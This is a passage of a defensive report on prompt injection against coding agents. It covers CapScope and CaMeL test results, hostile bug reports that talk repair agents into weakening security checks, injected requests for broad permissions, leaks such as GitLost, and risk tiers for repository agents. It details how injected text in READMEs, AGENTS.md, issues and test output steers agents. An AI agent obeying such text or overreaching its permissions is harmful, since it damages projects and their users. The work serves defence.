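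An orchestrator diagnoses the bug, a runner runs the failing tests, a patcher edits the source code and a verifier runs the tests again. When the orchestrator delegates a step, it requests capabilities for the agent that will do it. The harness grants a requested capability (*e*, *φ′*) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, *φ*) with the same effect and a test at least as broad, meaning *φ′*(*a*) ⇒ *φ*(*a*) for all arguments *a*. For example, if the ceiling allows writes to the `src` folder, the harness can grant write access to a single file in it, but it can't grant write access to the whole folder if the ceiling covers only one file.

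Before an agent makes any tool call, the harness looks in that agent's own store for a capability that covers the call. If it finds none, it blocks the call and tells the model. A developer can approve an extra capability during the session, but the model cannot.

Separate stores help with the tampered test that prints a false notice about a signing key. The runner has to read the test output, so it reads the notice too. The runner is allowed to run tests but not write files, so its request to change the key fails. A single list of permissions for the whole task would have allowed the change, because the patcher needs write access to the source code.

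### Results from 300 attacked repairs

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects with one bug each. They put a hostile instruction in a README, an AGENTS.md file, a skill file, a source comment or the test output. The instruction asked the agent to run one of the project's utilities or to write to a project file. Either action could be legitimate in another task, but neither was needed to fix the bug. They ran every combination three times under four sets of rules, all with qwen3.5-flash, and then checked the disk for a trace that only the attack would leave.

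| Rules | Attacks carried out | Bugs repaired | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions was almost useless because it blocked familiar dangers such as deleting whole folders, while the attacks involved ordinary work inside the project. The policy written for each task did better, but every agent shared it, including the one that read the hostile text.

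With CapScope, the model still requested the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in all but three. All three successful attacks came from AGENTS.md, which the orchestrator normally reads. Bouras and colleagues trace the remaining attacks to two causes. A grant can be wider than its step requires, or the injected text can influence how the orchestrator describes a step and which permissions it requests. In both cases, the action must still fall below the ceiling.

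CapScope appears to reduce the number of successful repairs only slightly, and a difference of four runs could be chance. Two of CapScope's seven failures occurred because the initial prediction left out a write permission the repair needed. In another two, the runner worked out the correct edit, but the workflow never passed it to an agent that could make it. The other three runs passed their tests but exceeded the time limit.

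CapScope's effect on running time is harder to judge. On average, it took more than twice as long as an unrestricted agent, but every run contained an attack, and the model often repeated requests that the harness had blocked. The delay might be much shorter without attacks. It could be longer on larger jobs, because it is harder to predict from file names what a long refactoring will touch.

CapScope also has gaps that only a sandbox can fill. Running `pytest` runs the project's code, so a tampered test could skip the false notice and overwrite the key file directly, and CapScope would register only a permitted test run. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge such indirect effects. They also say that CapScope does not keep data confidential, since search commands can read files outside an agent's read permission.

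### CaMeL and the dual-model pattern

CaMeL develops an idea that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). In that pattern, a privileged model has tools but reads only trusted input, mainly the user's request. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them. To summarise an email, for example, the controller fetches it, gives it to the quarantined model and stores the summary under a name such as `$VAR2`. The privileged model can then tell the controller to display `$VAR2` without reading the summary. It may read the quarantined model's answer only if software can first verify it, for example by checking that it is a category from a fixed list.

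Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad" because it would be complicated to build and worse to use. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found a security gap in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the gap with their example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, even though it made the right plan and read no hostile text.

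Debenedetti and colleagues closed this gap with CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and labels every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026). The interpreter also tracks which values the program computed from which others, so an address that the quarantined model found in the notes counts as coming from the notes.

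Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy for that tool. An email policy might allow messages to known recipients and have the interpreter ask the user about anyone else. CaMeL's capabilities are labels attached to pieces of data, whereas CapScope's capabilities belong to agents.

Such labels address the problem behind GitLost, in which an agent copied private code into a public comment. The private file's text would carry a label listing its permitted readers, and a policy for comments could block its publication. CapScope has no equivalent, and neither does a staged write that checks only the kind and number of changes.

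The 2025 paper claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", which tests agents on email, banking, travel and workplace chat, but it did not claim to have solved prompt injection. Somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users who must approve many actions may start to approve them without looking. Willison was enthusiastic about the design but nervous about the policies, which he finds hard to write even after two decades of work on application security.

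### Later tests of CaMeL

CaMeL prevents attacks well but also stops agents from completing many ordinary tasks. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded, compared with 41.5% against the unprotected agent, but the share of tasks completed fell from 61.9% to 30.9%. *Twin Agent* allowed the planner fewer retries than the original CaMeL study, which reported about 35% completion for this model.

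Newer models cope better with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, leaving out all security policies to isolate the effect of planning in advance. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

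That is still a major drawback, and the same study raises doubts about how much the strongest models benefit from CaMeL. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 obeyed only 1.5%. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the model might succeed more often than the fixed attacks in this benchmark.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent delegates to another. In their demonstration, an orchestrator got job applications from a database agent, had its quarantined model summarise them, and passed the summary to a notification agent to send to a colleague. The database contained an injection. The planners in the orchestrator and the database agent did not read it, but the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its message to the notification agent. The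 notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to an outside address.

The fix splits every message between agents into two parts: an instruction that may not depend on any tool output, and a set of values that the receiving planner cannot read. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and no attack succeeded against the fixed version. The fix lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points. CapScope lets tainted text pass between its agents and relies on the receiving agent's limited permissions to contain the damage.

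Other criticisms concern the fixed plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent that cannot revise its plan can keep failing the same call after a harmless change in its environment. A planner can prepare alternatives in advance, as Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues did in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo, and the agents retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An attacker could still choose which branch the program took by feeding it false observations, which they call branch steering.

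Foerster and colleagues point out that the problem is harder when the untrusted data contains the steps the agent needs to follow. Bug reports are often like this, because a good one lists the steps to reproduce the fault. An agent that is not allowed to follow steps from the report may be unable to confirm the bug.

According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), even when a request is correctly blocked, an attacker who can see its arguments may learn about the private data behind them, whereas the name of the blocked tool reveals nothing. Anyone can read workflow logs in public repositories, so a project that uses such a design should log only the tool's name.

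CaMeL's policies also check only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a program that checks the complete plan before anything runs, using temporal logic to express rules about the order of calls. A project could require that no path through the plan opens a pull request before the tests have run, written **A**[¬open_pull_request **U** run_tests]. If a plan violates the rule, the checker returns the offending path and the planner can try again. This avoids discovering the violation halfway through, but the checker cannot assess the contents of the pull request.

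### One bug report under both designs

In the previous section, a stranger's bug report described a crash on uploads with accented file names and also asked for a weaker check on file types. A maintainer now asks an agent to fix the bug in this issue and open a pull request. Neither research team tested such a task, but their rules are explicit enough to work out how they would apply.

CapScope sets permissions from the trusted request, but this request only points to an issue written by a stranger. If the harness includes the issue when the model predicts which permissions it needs, the stranger can influence the limit on those permissions. If the harness leaves the issue out, the model has to guess which files matter and will probably ask for write access to all the source code. The maintainer can avoid both problems by restating the bug in a sentence, such as "uploads with accented file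 names crash", which should be enough to limit writing to the upload module and its tests.

An agent without write access can then read the issue and report to the orchestrator, which describes the repair to the patcher. The extra request may still reach the patcher, because CapScope doesn't restrict what agents tell each other. If the patcher then changes the file-type check, the harness permits the edit because the check is in the upload module.

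Under CaMeL, the privileged model writes a program without reading the issue. The program fetches the issue and has the quarantined model pick the faulty file from a list of the project's files and write a corrected version. It then runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and opens the pull request. The new code carries a label showing that it depends on a stranger's text. A policy that rejects such values would block every fix for this issue, while one that accepts them lets the weaker check through. Asking a person to decide amounts to ordinary review of the pull request. The label doesn't help the reviewer, because it is the same for the line that repairs the crash and the line that weakens the check.

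The table marks where the stranger's text can still shape the result.

| Step | CapScope | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Set permissions or write the plan | Nothing, if the issue stays out of the prediction | Nothing |
| Locate the fault | Which files the agents examine and suspect | Which of the listed files the program opens |
| Choose the next step | The orchestrator's instructions, and the permissions it requests below the ceiling | Which of the prepared branches the program takes |
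| Write the patch | Any line in the permitted files | Any line of the new code |
| Run the tests | What the changed code does when it runs | What the changed code does when it runs |
| Open the pull request | The title and description | The title and description, unless the plan fixes them |

Both designs would stop the agent from editing the release workflow or, given suitable policies, from opening a second pull request. These important limits hold even if the attacker fully controls the model. But they don't cover the stranger's request, which was for a change to the upload code, because the maintainer had authorised changes to that code.

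### When the permitted change is the harmful one

The published tests of these defences hardly cover the risk of a harmful line within the requested patch. In CapScope's tests, the attacker tried to trigger an action that the repair didn't need, and in AgentDojo, the attacker's goal is separate from the user's task. Such a line would not count as a successful attack in either.

For *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) wrote 51 hostile but realistic bug reports for copies of Django, Flask and three other well-known Python projects, and gave them to a repair agent that used Claude Sonnet 4. The agent produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches did what the attacker wanted.

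| Aim of the report | Reports | Patches that served the aim | Patches that failed the project's tests | Patches on which Copilot raised a security concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Leak secrets or run code during tests | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Waste the project's time | 13 | 13 | 1 | 2 |

A conventional scanner, CodeQL, flagged none of the patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review commented on 30, but it marked many of those comments as low confidence and hid them by default. The best filter for incoming reports, a 2025 model with a purpose-written prompt, caught 24 of the 51. Current models would probably repair and review code better, so these rates are a poor guide to today's risk.

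The kind of attack matters more than the rates. An attacker can succeed by filing a report that argues against an earlier security fix with a false claim about the software. The agent accepts the claim because it has been told to fix what the report describes. The attacker doesn't need to pose as the operator or ask for an unusual tool. Separating instructions from data doesn't help, because the false claim is part of the data the agent needs for its task. Human maintainers face the same deception. An experienced developer and a security specialist found the reports plausible at first glance, though they thought closer examination would have exposed most of them.

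### Which tasks tolerate strict separation

Strict separation works when the maintainer's request already determines the change and the untrusted text supplies only a value that software can check. For example, software can check that an issue label is on the list of allowed labels. It can also check that the package registry offers the version requested in a dependency update, although somebody still has to decide whether to trust the new version. For such tasks, CaMeL's plan can be short and its policies simple.

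Fixing a bug that a stranger reported does not fit this approach. Hu and colleagues tested agents on 232 real bugs in open-source projects, adding instructions to each issue to create a certain file or delete an existing one. An unprotected agent with GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs and followed the injected instructions in 97% of the attacks. They then split the agent so that the half with write access received nothing from the half that read the issue. The split agent followed no injected instructions, but it also fixed no bugs because the half with write access never learned what was wrong.

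Their own design, Twin Agent, lets the reading half send hints of up to 100 characters. It fixed 62.5% of the bugs, and none of the original attacks succeeded. When they designed attacks specifically for it, 4.7% succeeded, and the design provides no formal guarantee. With hints of this length, it cost about twice as much to run as the unprotected agent. Longer hints helped with repairs but gave attackers more opportunity.

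This result is impressive against instructions to create or delete files, which have nothing to do with the bug. It is less informative about the upload check, because the false claim that a list of file types is out of date fits easily in a hundred characters and looks like exactly the kind of information a hint should contain.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) offers another way to restrict what passes between agents. The agent that reads the report sends a list of suspicious code regions to the agent that writes the fix, which never reads the report itself. An attacker can't use a list of locations to argue for a weaker check. The list also contains no explanation of the fault, so this should work best for bugs that a skilled reader could spot once they knew where to look. Having a maintainer restate the report in one sentence has a similar effect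 and conveys more, but takes a minute per issue.

Many other coding tasks resemble the bug repair. Users' feature requests and reviewers' comments on patches are useful only if their meaning shapes the code. For these tasks, a project can limit where the agent writes and what else it can reach, but it has to judge the code itself by other means.

### What tests, sandboxes and review add

Project tests caught 12 of the 51 hostile patches. They were most effective against reports meant to undo a security fix, probably because some of those fixes had come with tests. A project can improve on this with little effort by adding a test whenever it fixes a vulnerability and by denying the patching agent write access to existing tests. CapScope can express the second rule directly, as a write permission that covers the source folder but not the test folder.

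All ten patches that tried to leak secrets or run the attacker's code passed the tests. A sandbox is the right defence against them. If the job that runs the tests has no secrets and no open network connection, most such patches have little to steal and nowhere to send it. The sandbox also restricts the code that a permitted command runs, which is CapScope's main gap. But it protects only the machine that runs the tests, and a weakened upload check does its damage later, on the servers of people who install the release.

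Maintainers still have to review the agent's patches. Przymus and colleagues put the cost of a hostile report at about three hundredths of a cent and that of one automatic repair at 87 cents, excluding review. An attacker can therefore produce plausible patches faster than maintainers can examine them, which is another reason to limit how many repairs an agent may start for strangers.

Narrow permissions make review easier. If the patcher could write to only one module, reviewers know that its edits are confined to that module and can concentrate on those edits. The one-sentence restatement also helps, because reviewers can compare every changed line with a request written by someone they trust. In the upload example, the new file types have nothing to do with accented names, so a reviewer who has read only the maintainer's sentence would have good reason to ask why the patch includes those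 types.

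## Risk tiers for agents that act on repositories

Few projects could apply every protection described so far to every agent they run, so they need a way to decide which agents get the most demanding ones. The best single guide is how much harm an agent could do if an injection succeeded. A maintainer has no time to restate each issue for a bot that only sets labels, while an agent that can publish releases needs much more than a filter for hidden text.

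### Expected loss

The expected loss from prompt injection is roughly *n* × *p* × *h*, where *n* is the number of hostile texts that reach the agent, *p* is the chance that the model follows any given one, and *h* is the harm the agent can then do.

Suppose 200 hostile texts reach an agent and the model follows each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the model follows each with a probability of 0.1% instead, the chance is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. That is much lower, but few maintainers would accept an 18% chance of a malicious release.

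Suppose a wrong label takes a maintainer five minutes to fix, and a malicious release takes the project and its users 1,000 hours to repair. The table shows the expected loss for each combination of agent and model. The figures for releases include only the first successful attack, assuming the project would then shut the agent down.

| What the agent can do | Model follows 1% of attacks | Model follows 0.1% of attacks |
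|---|---|---|
| Set labels | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Publish a release | 870 hours | 180 hours |

The better model reduces the expected loss from the agent that can publish by a factor of about five. Limiting the agent to labels reduces it by a factor of more than 5,000 with either model. The figures of five minutes and 1,000 hours are invented, but the gap would remain very large with any plausible ones.

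Real attack attempts are not independent, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed. This dependence changes the chance that an attack succeeds, but not what a successful attacker can do.

Maintainers also have more control over permissions than over the other two quantities. Outsiders decide how much hostile text to send, and the model's developer largely determines how often the model follows it. Before anyone attacks, a maintainer can check whether a token can push commits.

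The three quantities also affect one another. An agent with publishing credentials attracts more determined attackers than a labelling bot does, so the expected loss probably rises faster than the harm from a single successful attack.

The weak point of this argument is *h*, because nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten the harm from a release that hasn't happened. A project therefore can't really calculate its expected loss, but it can usually rank its agents by the harm they could do, which is all that tiers require.

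### Official and industry guidance

Public guidance supports grading agents by risk but doesn't define the tiers. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards accordingly.

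The agencies come closest to setting risk tiers when they recommend that several agents approve an action with moderate stakes and that a person also approve one with high stakes. They don't define "moderate" or "high". Elsewhere they list system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as cases where errors have serious consequences, but a maintainer can't infer from these how to rate a commit to the main branch. Requiring several agents to agree also may not protect well against injection, because agents that read the same hostile issue may make the same mistake.

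Two of the agencies' invented examples illustrate why an agent's permissions matter more than its job description. In one, an organisation gives an agent broad write access to company devices to install security patches. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In the other, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output, and an attacker who compromises one low-risk tool can then change contracts and approve payments.

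The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks would, if taken literally, rule out an agent that commits to a widely used project. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August. The agencies presumably expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks, since they also recommend requiring human approval before high-impact actions and giving an agent credentials only when it needs them.

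In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The Forum rates a tool's risk by the data it can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. It notes that an injection with little effect on a tightly sandboxed agent could cause a data leak if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials. For higher-risk uses, it suggests a restriction much like Meta's Rule of Two. But its security principles do not sort agents into tiers, and deployers have to decide which uses are higher-risk.

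The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in January 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts over 80 substantive replies and lists risk-tiered human oversight among the most repeated requests. Docusign, for example, described an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May, reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need some adaptation. The NIST document summarises what commenters wanted and does not set requirements.

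On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities and permissions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, organisations should apply them based on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. People should become involved as the stakes rise. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and this distinction is also the reason to classify agents by permission. The article lists no risk levels.

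Earlier in October, NIST and two other US agencies published practices for incidents that occur while organisations train or evaluate agents. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. They treat an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker asked for it. A compromise like Cline's would therefore fall outside the definition, however much harm it did.

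### Five tiers

The tiers below are based on the incidents, tests and designs in the earlier sections, and no agency or standards body has endorsed them. They grade the worst result of a successful injection by four criteria: reversibility, reach, how soon someone would notice, and whether a person must act before the change takes effect. Reversibility covers the harm as well as the change itself, because reverting a commit restores the file but does not recover a key that the committed code has stolen. Reach is the number of people and machines the change affects before somebody intervenes.

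| Tier | Reversibility | Reach | Detection | Must a person act first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read only**, with private reports to maintainers | High: they can discard the report | The people who read the report | When they check it | Yes |
| **Labels and comments** | High, unless a comment reveals a secret | Readers of the thread, and programs that act on labels or comments | Minutes to days | Usually |
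| **Proposed changes**, such as pull requests | High until somebody merges them | Reviewers, and any job that runs the branch | During review, if the reviewer spots the problem | Yes, to merge |
| **Commits to shared branches or workflow files** | High for the files, often low for the effects of code that has run | Every developer and job that uses the branch | Possibly weeks or longer | No |
| **Publishing, secrets and deployment** | Low once users have installed the software or a thief has the key | All users, and everything the secret gives access to | Minutes for an unusual release, perhaps never for a stolen key | No |

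A secret belongs in the top tier if it lets its holder publish software, deploy it or read private data. A key for a paid language model poses less risk if the project has capped spending on the model.

Permission to change workflow files is also close to the top tier. The joint guidance recommends that organisations prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and an agent that edits a workflow may be able to change its own, because the workflow determines which jobs receive the project's secrets. If a job can use those secrets without a person's approval, the agent belongs in the top tier.

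Detection often takes the least work of the four to improve. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, and NIST's principles also include a record that the agent cannot alter. Such a record doesn't prevent an attack, but it may let maintainers find out what happened in hours instead of weeks.

The next table gives the minimum isolation for an agent in each tier that reads outsiders' text.

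| Tier | Minimum isolation |
|---|---|
| **Read only** | A read-only token for one repository; no secrets within the agent's reach; network access only to approved sites |
| **Labels and comments** | The same limits; no shell or file-writing tools; no cache or folder shared with a more privileged job; a separate job that accepts only labels from a fixed list and writes only to the issue or pull request that started the run |
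| **Proposed changes** | A shell only inside a sandbox without secrets; configuration files only from the main branch; a separate job that limits the number of pull requests and rejects edits to workflows, configuration and existing tests; test runs without secrets; a person who reads the code before merging |
| **Commits to shared branches or workflow files** | No outsiders' text in the committing agent's context, except values that software can check; a task description written by a maintainer; write access only to the folders the task needs |
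| **Publishing, secrets and deployment** | No agent that has read outsiders' text; a conventional release workflow with short-lived credentials and no shared cache; a person who approves the exact version |

The requirements are much stricter for an agent that can commit changes than for one that can only propose them. An agent that only proposes changes can read strangers' issues, because a person still decides what happens to the result. Once an agent can commit, a person no longer has to approve the change, and no automatic check tested so far reliably distinguishes a good patch from a harmful one. A project that wants an agent to fix bugs reported by strangers should therefore let it propose the fix and leave the merge to a person.

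The exception for checkable values covers tasks such as dependency updates. An agent may take a version number from an outside source and commit it if other software confirms that the version is on the maintainers' approved list.

An agent that commits code has to read the project's files, many of which outsiders wrote. The tiers treat merged text as the project's own because a maintainer accepted it. This is a compromise, since a maintainer may have merged a hostile instruction without noticing.

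### Finding an agent's effective permissions

An agent's tier depends on both its own settings and how other programs use what it writes. Maintainers should start with its token, secrets and tools, and treat a shell as permission to do anything the machine allows. Next, they should list everything the agent can write that another program later reads, such as caches, files, labels and issue text. If a more privileged job trusts any of these, the agent may be able to use that job's permissions too. Maintainers then have to check what that job can write in the same way, and continue until they find no new permissions.

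Whoever assigns the tier also needs to consider what people and workflows do with the agent's answers. The agent belongs in the highest tier it can reach by any of these routes.

Cline's triage bot would belong in the labels and comments tier by its token alone, but it belonged in the top tier because it could reach the release credentials. Without its shell, it would have been in the labels and comments tier and could still have read every new issue.

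GitHub has since closed the direct route through the cache, so an identical bot would probably rank lower today. An agent can also move to a higher risk tier without any change to its own configuration, for example when somebody edits another workflow. A project should repeat the classification whenever it changes a workflow or adds a credential. The organisation with the purchasing agent failed to do this.

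A review agent may have permission only to comment on pull requests and approve them. If the project automatically merges whatever the agent approves, the agent can in effect commit to the main branch. If every merge also starts a release, the agent can publish software. Removing the agent's tools would not lower its tier, because an attacker can manipulate a review even when the agent has no tools.

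The project could require a person's approval as well, which would return the agent to the labels and comments tier as long as that person reads the code rather than just relying on the agent's verdict. It could instead limit automatic merging to changes that software can verify, such as the dependency updates just described. Or it could automatically merge only changes written by project members. This would keep strangers from submitting hostile code for automatic approval, although hostile text could still reach the agent through a dependency or a merged file.

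A developer's local agent is harder to assign to a tier. It usually runs under the developer's own account, so without a sandbox it may be able to use saved GitHub credentials, publishing keys and the files of unrelated projects. That access would put it in the top tier even if the developer has only asked it to fix a test.

An agent's permissions can grow over time, because developers can tell the harness to stop asking about certain commands. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had set up such a rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Some of these rules are surely narrow and harmless, but each one is part of the agent's effective permissions.

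A local agent probably faces fewer attacks than a bot that any stranger can start, because the agent reads outsiders' text only when the developer's work involves an issue, a dependency or somebody else's repository. The developer may also be watching. But these advantages don't reduce what a successful attack could do.

The developer can run the agent in a container that holds only the current project and no credentials, and push commits from outside it. The agent can then only propose changes, which the developer reviews. This makes everyday work less convenient. Some developers might use the container only for unfamiliar repositories and strangers' issues, but they would have to recognise risky sessions in advance.

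### The cost in usefulness

Tests by Isbarov, Hu and their colleagues showed that strict isolation makes agents less useful. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that restricting an agent's scope may limit its usability, and it leaves deployers to weigh the restrictions against usability.

Tiers reduce the capability that agents lose to isolation by applying the strictest measures to only a few. A labelling bot loses very little. An agent that proposes fixes can still read the whole bug report and run the tests in its sandbox. Agents that would otherwise commit or publish on their own lose the most, because their changes have to wait for a person.

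If an agent proposes 20 fixes a week and a careful review of each takes 15 minutes, a maintainer needs five hours a week to review them. A volunteer may not have that time, and a tier scheme doesn't provide it. The maintainer can then accept fewer fixes or merge some without reading them.

The Forum suggests a more flexible approach called adaptive least privilege, in which an agent receives a permission only when a task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. This would help a local agent that publishes a release once a month, because the agent would have no publishing credential for an injection to exploit during the rest of the month. It would do less for a triage bot that needs the same permission for every new issue, because hostile text in an issue would reach the bot while the permission is active. The Forum names recurring tasks as a drawback of the approach.

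If a project is experimental and has no users or valuable secrets, its owner can reasonably let an agent commit directly. This changes once other people start using the code. The owner may not notice when that happens, so it is worth choosing a cutoff for direct commits in advance, such as the first public release.

The overhead of a tier scheme seems acceptable for projects with many users. These projects already require human review for most people's changes, so requiring it for agents adds work but no new kind of delay. However, measurements so far cover individual defences and small sets of tasks, so the overhead of a complete scheme is still uncertain.

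### Agents that leak without changing anything

Tiers based only on what agents can change would underrate the risk from some agents. The agent in the GitLost attack could read a private repository and post one comment, and it published private code. Its write permissions alone would have put it in the labels and comments tier.

Maintainers need to rate an agent both on what it can change and on what it can reveal, then assign it the higher of the two tiers. An agent that can read private code and post in public belongs in the top tier, because nobody can take back what it has published. The read-only tier covers only agents whose reports go to people who are already allowed to see everything the agent has read.

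An agent's tier can therefore change when only the audience for its answers changes. Suppose a company's agent reads ten private repositories and answers questions in an internal chat open only to the developers of those repositories. This agent counts as read-only. If the company lets it answer the same questions in a public issue thread, it moves to the top tier.

Limiting what the agent reads is more reliable than trying to block every outgoing channel, since even a download counter can leak data. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents tend to accumulate prompts, internal documents and keys, which makes them attractive targets. A read-only agent for a public project can avoid most of this risk because it needs no secrets and the code is already public.

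The choice is harder for private projects, where an agent that answers customers' questions may be useful only because it can read the private code. The company could have an employee check each answer before the agent posts it, or give the agent only documents that the company would be willing to publish. The second option needs no approvals, but the agent will know less.

### How much a person's approval is worth

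The tiers depend on people to approve merges and releases, and reviewers miss some harmful changes. In the earlier example with 200 attacks that each have a 1% chance of success, a reviewer who catches nine out of ten harmful changes lowers the chance of at least one success from 87% to 18%, the same as cutting the model's rate of falling for attacks tenfold. A tired reviewer who catches only half lowers it to about 63%. Because human approval only reduces the chance of harm, a project shouldn't treat it as a hard boundary like withholding a credential the agent would need to do the damage.

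The reviewer may also make the same mistake as the agent, since a false claim about an old security fix can mislead both. Review adds the most protection when the reviewer has information the agent lacks, such as why the project added a certain check.

The joint guidance recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when to ask for approval. Otherwise, an agent that has accepted a hostile instruction as legitimate might see no reason to ask.

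Agents' requests for permission need similar caution. Yang and colleagues found that hostile text in a repository can lead a coding agent to request a lasting permission much broader than its task requires. They also found that if the developer grants it, the agent may later take harmful actions without asking again.

A lasting permission is harder to judge than a single action because it covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. Developers would be safer if they approved only single actions during a session and wrote any lasting rules themselves, after checking what else each rule would allow. The drawback is that they would see more prompts.

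The Forum warns that people may ignore approval requests or click through them, which can create an illusion of oversight. A developer who has approved fifty harmless commands in a morning is unlikely to study the next one closely. The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

Projects can respond by asking for fewer approvals. A bot that can only apply labels from a fixed list needs none, and a coding agent in a sandbox without secrets can run most commands without asking because those commands can do little harm there. Maintainers can then save their attention for merges and releases.

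It is better to ask for a person's approval at merge than during the agent's session. The agent has already finished by then, so the reviewer can see every changed line and can leave the pull request until tomorrow without delaying the agent. Because a prompt during a session interrupts the developer and stops the agent until somebody answers, approving is the quickest way to continue.
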